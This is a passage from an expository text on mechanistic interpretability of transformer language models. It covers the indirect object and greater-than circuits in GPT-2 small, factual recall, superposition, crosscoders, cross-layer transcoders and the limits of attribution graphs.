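An induction circuit can consist of only two heads, but researchers have also traced longer circuits, in which components in many layers depend on each other. The most detailed early example is in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was higher than the repeated name's 99.3% of the time, and 3.56 higher on average.

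A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads, but the full paper lists 26.) The table shows them in order of depth, with layers counted from zero.

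| Class | Heads | Layers | Position | Attends mainly to | Output affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7, 8 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name mover heads |
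| Name mover heads | 3 | 9, 10 | final "to" | "Mary" | logits |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | 10, 11 | final "to" | "Mary" | logits, in the opposite direction |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | 9–11 | final "to" | varies | logits, mostly when the name movers are missing |

Information about the first "John" reaches the second by two routes. In one, duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write that the name has occurred before, and where. In the other, a previous-token head records at "went" that the previous token was "John", which lets induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went". Because "went" comes right after the first "John", the induction heads' output also contains information about where the first "John" is.

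The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and copy the information stored there. Their output enters the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", and copy her name into the prediction. The circuit uses K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads, V-composition into the S-inhibition heads, and Q-composition into the name movers. One duplicate-token head and two of the induction heads have less focused attention and act through the keys of the S-inhibition heads instead of their values.

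### How path patching revealed the connections

Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with a second one that used the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They then used path patching to replace what one head sent to a chosen target with that head's output on the second prompt, and measured how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell.

They started at the logits and worked backwards:

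1. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect on the logits. They put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object on average. When the researchers applied these heads' OV circuits to a name, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So these heads copy names.
2. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affected the name movers' queries. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".
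3. Four heads affected the values of those S-inhibition heads. Two of them attended from the second "John" to the first, and two attended to "went".
4. Two heads, in layers 2 and 4, affected the keys of the induction heads at "went". Both attended mainly to the previous token.

The previous-token head in layer 4 and one of the induction heads in layer 5 are the same pair that *Talking Heads* examined.

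Wang and colleagues did not search exhaustively. For the name movers, they tested only the queries, because they expected the keys at "Mary" to contain little information about the task so early in the sentence. Their version of path patching also recomputes the MLPs between two heads, so a link that looks direct may depend on an MLP.

### Induction heads as pointers

At the second "John", an ordinary induction head would make "went" more likely. That doesn't help here, since the answer comes several words later and isn't "went". The later heads use the position instead.

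To show this, the researchers separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' output. One identifies the repeated name, and the other identifies its earlier position. They patched in outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were wrong, and found that a simple formula predicted the logit difference with an average error of 7% of its normal value:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

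$P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it indicates the other name's position. $T$ is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it indicates an unrelated name and −1 if it indicates the other name. When the position is wrong but the name is right, the formula gives −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The position signal therefore matters more than the name signal.

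The position signal came from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching their outputs with a wrong position caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in a different name at the same position caused a drop less than 8% as large.

Two of these induction heads also match and copy on repeated random tokens, so the usual test identifies them correctly. But the test can't show how later heads use their output. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode the position, and they say more research is needed to understand how these heads differ from those in the original account.

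### How complete is the circuit?

When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, a measure called faithfulness. High faithfulness is only limited evidence that a circuit is complete, because a reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup heads, scored higher. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46.

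A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, both should get worse by the same amount. This was roughly true for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

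The circuit also keeps all the MLPs active. Ablating the first MLP reversed the model's preference, and so did ablating all the later ones together. The MLPs are therefore necessary, but the account doesn't explain what they do.

Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model predicted "John" over "Mary" in 23% of prompts, up from less than 1%. Adding another "John" caused no such errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

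### Small channels between distant heads

The S-inhibition heads write into a 768-dimensional stream that many other components also use. *Talking Heads* investigates how the name movers pick out the S-inhibition heads' signal.

The composition scores that Elhage and colleagues used in their two-layer model did not help much. In GPT-2 small, pairs of heads that were known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into simpler parts:

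$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part reads one direction of the stream, $v_i$, and writes to one direction, $u_i$, with strength $s_i$.

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. Suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions. If the directions are unrelated, the heads' composition score is about 0.036. If one output direction of the earlier head exactly matches one input direction of the later head, the score rises to only about 0.039, because the other 63 directions outweigh the match. Scoring the matching part alone gives 0.125, while an unrelated part still gets about 0.036.

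In GPT-2 small, the connections stood out once the researchers scored the parts of each head separately. One part of an S-inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to a name mover head in layer 9. The duplicate-token head in layer 3 connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts. The heads span several layers, but each connection uses only one or two dimensions.

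The researchers confirmed that the model uses these channels. Deleting the highest-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head usually reduced the name mover's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7–14%. They also replaced a head's output with a point on the line to which its main part writes. Moving the point one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made the name mover avoid the second, whatever the names were. Patching these channels between prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference but changed the answer to the other name in only 35% of cases.

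A second task shows that the channel has limited capacity. Each prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. The researchers varied the outputs of three parts of the S-inhibition heads and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space made the name mover attend to different items. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the outputs by hand to values in a suitable region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

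*Talking Heads* found no comparably small channel between the previous-token head and the induction head. One plausible reason is that a single dimension can encode a choice between two positions, while a previous-token head has to distinguish thousands of possible tokens. The study covers only two small models, and its method does not work directly for the queries and keys of models with rotary position encoding, which many recent models use.

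### From attention heads to MLPs

Almost everything researchers understand about the indirect object circuit happens in attention heads. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit in the same model where MLPs do most of the computation. The prompts resemble "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which a sensible next token is a number above 32. On average, the total probability the model assigned to later years was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for years up to the start year.

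The circuit has two stages. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last "17" to "32" and copy it. Their output mainly supports "32", which would be a wrong answer. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11, which can't attend to earlier tokens such as "32", then turn this output into support for larger numbers.

The MLPs also depend on each other. Hanna and colleagues replaced each MLP's contribution with its value for a prompt whose start year ended in 01, for which nearly any end year is valid:

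| MLP | Drop when they replaced its direct effect on the logits | Drop when they replaced its effect through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

The MLP in layer 8 mostly prepares the input for later MLPs. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 support the numbers above 32, and the MLP in layer 11 supports roughly the next 50 years, which rules out implausibly long wars. The comparison is spread out even within layer 10, where no single neuron performs it but the ten most important neurons added together perform a rough version.

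When the researchers fed the 01 prompts into every path outside the circuit, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they fed the prompts only into the circuit, the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones.

How the MLPs represent the start year is less clear. The heads' outputs arrange the years in order, which seems a natural basis for comparing them. The model must also use information in a form that linear probes can't read, because the score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7% when the researchers erased everything that a linear probe could read about the year from these outputs.

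### Components that recur across tasks

Two of the seven heads in the greater-than circuit (head 5 in layer 5 and head 9 in layer 6) are induction heads in the indirect object circuit. The prompt contains "17" twice, and "32" follows the first occurrence, so induction heads at the last "17" should attend to "32". The two heads' output marks the position of a name in the indirect object circuit and provides a number for the MLPs to compare in the greater-than circuit.

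*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the team behind *Talking Heads*, looked for larger overlaps. It found that the indirect object circuit shares components with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, in which the model also has to select one item from a list and reject the others. In preliminary tests, the circuits for predicting larger numbers and naming capitals had virtually no overlap with the indirect object circuit. Sharing two heads is compatible with that result, since two heads are a small part of either circuit. Reuse therefore seems to depend on whether two tasks need similar operations, but the researchers could not say how common reuse is.

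Hanna and colleagues tested whether the model reuses the circuit on other prompts. When they ablated every connection outside the original circuit, the model kept 98.8% of its performance on sentences about when something started and ended, 88.9% on price ranges, and only 67.8% on a list of increasing years. Adding one MLP and two heads to the circuit raised the last figure to 90.3%, so the model uses an extended version of the circuit for that task.

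The model also used the circuit where it shouldn't. If a sentence said that a war *ended* in 1732 and started in the year 17…, the model still predicted numbers above 32, using the same components. The circuit would have given a sensible answer for "1732 is smaller than 17", but there the model used different components and failed. Recognising the circuit on a new prompt is therefore good evidence of what the model will answer, but not of whether the answer will be correct.

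Labels such as "name mover" describe a component's role in the task that researchers happened to study. Most of the name movers also support the correct next token on repeated random tokens, which need not include names. The S-inhibition heads are also active in ordinary comma-separated lists. So it would be misleading to say that layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small are the layers that identify repeated names, even though they contain the heads that do this for Mary and John.

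### Factual recall in steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied larger models: the 48-layer version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". They describe three steps:

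1. **Enrichment.** Early MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, "Music".
2. **Movement of the relation.** Attention heads carry information about "is owned by" to the last position.
3. **Extraction.** Heads in later layers use the relation to select the right attribute from the subject's representation.

The researchers measured enrichment by applying the unembedding matrix to the stream at the last subject token. They then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced the share by about 88% in GPT-2, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

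Blocking attention from the last position to selected words over several neighbouring layers showed when information moved. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the relation had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did, even when the relation came after the subject in the sentence. We would expect this if the last position needs the relation before it can select an attribute.

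For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's attention output supported the final answer more strongly than any other token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The attention heads do more than pass on a finished answer. When extraction took place, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens supported by the subject's representation, but first in the attention output.

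Some of the factual knowledge may also be in the heads' weights. In about 30% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's OV circuit connected the subject's tokens to the attribute. These results suggest that many facts don't work like the Colosseum example, where an MLP supplies "Rome" and a head only copies it. The connection between a building and its city may instead be split between early MLPs and later heads.

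The steps also overlap. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) blocked attention from the relation's earlier words to the subject, and found that these words normally receive information about the subject before the last position does. Some heads then draw on both the subject and the relation. Blocking attention only from the last position to the subject therefore misses part of the information flow, a limitation that Geva and colleagues also acknowledge.

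### What changes in larger models

In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the prediction of the indirect object. But some of these heads did not attend to either name, so the name-mover account did not fully apply even to the next larger model in the family.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies the same task in three GPT-2 models and in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. It looks for two "cores", subspaces of a model's activations that control the answer, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the prompt. Intervening on the cores reversed the preference between the two names in every model, so the dependence on these two positions holds in all of them.

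The information is more spread out in the other five models than in GPT-2 small, though. In GPT-2 small, removing the core at the repeated name reduced performance to 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the other models, removing that core alone left performance at 0.76–0.88, and only removing both cores brought it down to 0.55 or less. A larger subspace at the repeated name was enough in some models, but it needed 200 dimensions in Qwen2.5 and 448 in Gemma 2, compared with 13 in GPT-2 small. In Llama 3.1, neither position was enough on its own at any size tested.

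These measurements concern token positions rather than heads. They suggest that larger models also collect information at the repeated name and use it at the end, but not that they do so with duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. The difference also appears within the GPT-2 family, so size may not be its only cause. Kamath and colleagues found that induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku was similarly diffuse on the prompt about Aunt Sally.

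### An order without fixed layers

The longest chain of heads in the indirect object circuit runs from a previous-token head to an induction head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover. Each head after the first depends on the output of the one before it, so the chain takes at least four layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so there are 495 ways to assign the four heads to layers in that order. The order is fixed only where one step depends on another. For example, the duplicate-token heads don't depend on the induction heads, so either could come first. In factual recall, the model can enrich the subject and move the relation in overlapping layers, but both steps have to come before extraction.

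Training can also produce a different set of heads for the same task. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained from different random starting points. It looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient for indirect object identification, using a threshold of 0.9 on its scale. This set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. Wang and colleagues counted 26 because they included every head they found to be involved. Since the number is the same in all five Stanford models, the difference from GPT-2 small may be due to the training data or procedure rather than the random start.

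Layer numbers are even less useful for comparing models of different depths. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the heads whose weights connect subjects with attributes are mostly in layers 24 to 45. GPT-J recalls facts through the same sequence of steps but has only 28 layers.

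## Can a single feature be spread over several layers?

The circuits in GPT-2 small consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, each in a single layer, but what these components represent may be spread over several layers. In the greater-than circuit, for example, MLPs in four layers contribute to the comparison of years. Researchers therefore also study features, which are properties of a text that a network represents, usually as directions in its internal vectors. One layer might compute a feature alone, or several layers might each compute part of it.

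### Superposition within one layer

A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles.

For example, a plane can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

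The network stores the sum $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with the feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the component correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are active, each with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the component reads both at half their strength. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are rarely active at the same time.

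How many features fit also depends on how the network decodes them, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Two sparse features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A linear decoder then leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly if they are sparse enough.

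Superposition is a common explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can also occur when the features' directions are at right angles to each other and don't line up with the neurons.

Researchers often look for the features in a layer by training a sparse autoencoder on the layer's vectors. The autoencoder converts each vector into thousands or millions of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from the nonzero ones. This produces a dictionary that assigns a direction to each feature. Researchers then work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it.

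### Persistence and joint formation

A sparse autoencoder covers only one layer, but what a layer writes to the residual stream persists in later layers. If layer 4 writes a feature, separate autoencoders for layers 5 to 30 may each learn it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, gives an example with five layers. Two features are present in all five, and the model combines them into a third, present in the last three. Separate autoencoders would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features where there are only three.

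Persistence only means that later layers still have access to what one layer computed. Several layers may also form a feature jointly, which researchers call cross-layer superposition. Leaving out attention, two successive MLPs turn the stream $x$ into

$$x + m_1(x) + m_2\bigl(x + m_1(x)\bigr)$$

If the second of two MLPs doesn't use the first one's output, the two work in parallel, like a single MLP with twice as many neurons. A feature can then depend on neurons in both. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this may be natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps.

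Joint formation, in which two layers each compute part of a feature, is hard to distinguish from amplification, in which one layer computes the feature and a later layer strengthens it. Suppose a feature has strength 0.6 after layer 10 and 1.0 after layer 11. Layer 11 may have computed the additional 0.4 from the same earlier information that layer 10 used, or it may have read the 0.6 and added to it. Path patching could distinguish the two. If researchers remove layer 10's contribution from layer 11's input only, layer 11 still writes 0.4 under joint formation but writes nothing under amplification.

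### One dictionary for many layers

Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads from and writes to several layers:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, f + b^{\ell}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{x}^\ell$ is its reconstruction. Each feature has one activation shared by all layers but a separate direction at each layer. A crosscoder therefore treats two signals in different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ.

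The researchers trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, although at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. The layers therefore share a lot of content, but this could be because information persists from one layer to the next.

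Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest in one layer and weaker before and after it. The decline was often gradual, and many features were substantially present in most or even all layers. When each feature was limited to a window of neighbouring layers, performance changed fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, so no typical span captured most of the benefit.

The features' directions were more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially. If the residual stream only carried a feature forward, its direction would stay the same, so later layers must be acting on these features, though not necessarily forming them jointly. Lindsey and colleagues point out that amplification would also produce gradual growth.

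They also trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. For features present in both, the two directions had only a weak positive correlation on average. This suggests a third possibility, that the MLP copies many features into new directions without otherwise changing them, which could explain the drift even if layers don't form features jointly.

### Transcoders

Autoencoders and crosscoders describe what a network represents, but not how it computes one feature from another. An MLP feature typically depends on many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 to make these connections easier to trace. A transcoder is a wider MLP with sparse activations, trained to reproduce the original MLP's output from the same input.

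In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers extended this to a cross-layer transcoder. Both kinds compute the activations of the features at layer $\ell$ from the stream at that layer:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\bigr)$$

JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The two kinds differ in how they approximate the MLP output at layer $L$:

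$$\text{per-layer:}\quad \hat{y}^{L} = W_{\text{dec}}^{L}\, a^{L} \qquad\qquad \text{cross-layer:}\quad \hat{y}^{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to L}\, a^{\ell}$$

In a cross-layer transcoder, features from layers 1 to 5 all contribute to the output of layer 5, whereas in a per-layer transcoder only features from layer 5 do. A feature that reads at layer 3 has a separate vector for the output of each layer from 3 to the last. Training these extra vectors takes a lot of compute. In a model with 17 MLPs, a feature writes to nine layers on average, so the transcoder has about nine times as many decoder weights as a per-layer one.

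Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active at each token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

### Attribution graphs

The researchers use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the possible outputs. The edges show how much each node contributes directly to later ones. If the attention patterns and normalisation factors are held fixed at their values for that prompt, the input to each feature is the sum of these contributions.

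For two features at the same position, leaving out paths through attention heads, the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell} \cdot e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. Suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 and reads at layer 3, and $t$ reads at layer 5. If the dot products for layers 3 and 4 are 0.3 and 0.5, the edge is 2 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.6. The edge combines what $s$ writes in both layers, so it doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

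Allowing a feature to span several layers can shorten an explanation considerably. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark", the graph made with per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features activated other Copenhagen features in later layers. With the cross-layer transcoder, these features collapsed into features at layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues regard most of this chain as repeated amplification, but they note that in the longer graph the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other from layer to layer. The shorter graph omits this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

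### A question with an unstated step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas. The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

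In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features then contribute to features that favour the word "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate step, so the model appears to use both methods at once.

The graph describes the transcoder's computation, so the researchers tested the graph on the original model. They grouped and labelled the features, then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

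In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They ran the same question with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised association between Dallas and Austin would not produce.

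Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. So the experiment shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much the model usually depends on them compared with the shortcut. Some of the effects on other features were guaranteed by the method, which holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. For this reason, they give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

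Each group in the graph contains several features, and each feature can write to every layer after the one where it reads, so the graph doesn't assign the two steps to two layers. The answer depends on the Texas features being active before the features that use them, but not on "Texas" being represented in one particular layer.

### How much does the substitute reproduce?

If a cross-layer transcoder replaces all the MLPs at once, the errors in each layer affect the next. Ameisen and colleagues tested this replacement in the 18-layer model, using only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest transcoder, the most likely token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. Since the test excluded easy tokens, the share would probably be higher on ordinary text.

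Attribution graphs use a version that matches the original model exactly on the given prompt, because the researchers add whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce as "error nodes". The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. The error nodes affect later features but are themselves unexplained.

A better measure is how much of the influence on the output runs through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score counts only influence that passes through features all the way from the prompt to the output. In one pair of graphs, it was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The completeness score, which gives credit for partial explanations, was almost the same for both (0.80 and 0.78). The main benefit of the cross-layer transcoder in this case was that error nodes interrupted fewer paths.

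Other researchers have obtained similar or higher scores with open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for transcoders of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the models and prompts differ.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original model and in the substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences between the two models grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are least reliable for the long chains that make cross-layer mechanisms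 interesting.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes.

### The missing account of attention

Attribution graphs show what information the attention heads move, but not why the heads attend where they do. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs include the effects of the OV circuits and omit the QK circuits.

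This leaves out the central step of induction. When Ameisen and colleagues applied their method to the prompt about Aunt Sally that Kamath and colleagues later used, the graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It did not show that the model attended to this name because "Aunt" came before it. Earlier work on two-layer models had explained this step, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could seem like a step backwards in this case.

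The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features for the text after "(B)", but not to anything that explained why 1945 was correct.

The interventions have a related limitation. The researchers keep the original attention patterns while they change features, so neither the graph nor the test includes any effect that a feature has by redirecting attention. Kamath and colleagues' analysis of attention scores addressed part of this problem.

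### Steps that the transcoder may skip

A feature that can write directly to later layers may replace several steps of the original computation with one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network that computes a Boolean function by a known method. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced its multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits. The paper also argues that common sparsity penalties encourage this.

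Suppose the first of two MLPs computes $p$, which is true if inputs $a$ and $b$ are both true. The second computes $q$, which is true if $p$ and a third input $c$ are both true. A faithful transcoder would have a first-layer feature for $p$ and a second-layer feature that reads $p$ and writes $q$.

But a cross-layer transcoder can give the right outputs for all eight possible inputs with two first-layer features. One is active for "$a$ and $b$ but not $c$" and writes $p$. The other is active for "$a$, $b$ and $c$" and writes $p$ into the first MLP's output and $q$ into the second's. This leaves out the step from $p$ to $q$. If researchers kept $p$ from reaching the second MLP, the original model would no longer produce $q$, but the transcoder still would.

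Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. It depends on each feature's activation multiplied by the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Suppose all activations and individual vectors have size 1. When all inputs are true, the penalty is 2 for two separate features but only $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ for a single feature with two vectors. When only $a$ and $b$ are true, it is 1 for both solutions. The actual penalty also levels off for large values, which favours the single feature even more. The crosscoder's penalty adds up the lengths of the vectors, which would remove the advantage of joining them but would not rule out the shortcut.

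Ameisen and colleagues agree that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right mechanism, so they treat the graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model. The California experiment is strong evidence that the step through Texas is real. Such tests are less useful for detecting a step the graph leaves out, because the graph has no feature for it that researchers could manipulate.

Some steps are also hard to skip. A feature is active if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature takes two digits as inputs and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the weighted sums for these two pairs add up to the same total as those for the first two. So no single feature can be active for only the pairs of digits that add up to 5. A shortcut would need separate features for many combinations of inputs, which is easy with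 three inputs but much harder with the inputs of a language model.

For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph contained an intermediate stage, with features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if both final digits were 9. The match may be partly luck, since suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if both final digits were 6.

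Per-layer transcoders avoid the shortcut, but if the dictionary for one layer lacks a feature, researchers can't trace the chain back past that layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can imply sharply different circuits for the same language model behaviour. The true circuit is unknown in such cases, so the disagreement alone does not show which tool is wrong.

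### Features that are single neurons

These methods assume that learned features are better units of analysis than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question this for transcoders that approximate one MLP at a time. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, they looked for "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron.

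Neuron features were rare in early layers but typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 models, the late-layer share rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest. Much of what researchers appear to discover with these transcoders is therefore already present in individual neurons.

The neuron features were also more reproducible. When the researchers trained a dictionary of about 32,000 features twice, 9,800 features had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. The pattern was weaker in a dictionary of one million features, where neuron features made up fewer than half of the recurring features but accounted for about three quarters of the recurring features' activations. Some of the other features may therefore correspond to something real in the model, but most depend on the training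 run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a substitute from only the most active neurons, with a trained linear correction. It reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLPs' outputs more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who didn't use the correction, had found neurons worse on both measures.

Transcoders still have an advantage for specific concepts. For a set of two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at high activations, but at lower activations the neurons responded to a wider mixture of things.

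Each transcoder in the study covers a single MLP, so it could not have found a feature that several layers form together. These results therefore don't show that each late feature belongs to one layer, as a neuron does. Two neurons in neighbouring layers could both write the same feature, and each would still count as a neuron feature in its own layer.

### What remains unproven

Shi and colleagues conclude that crosscoder evidence is compatible both with several layers forming a feature together and with later layers amplifying an existing one. They also found no published theory of how many features a model could store across layers. Existing limits on the number of features apply to a vector of a given width at one place in the network. To extend them across layers, researchers would first have to define which vectors in which layers jointly represent a feature.

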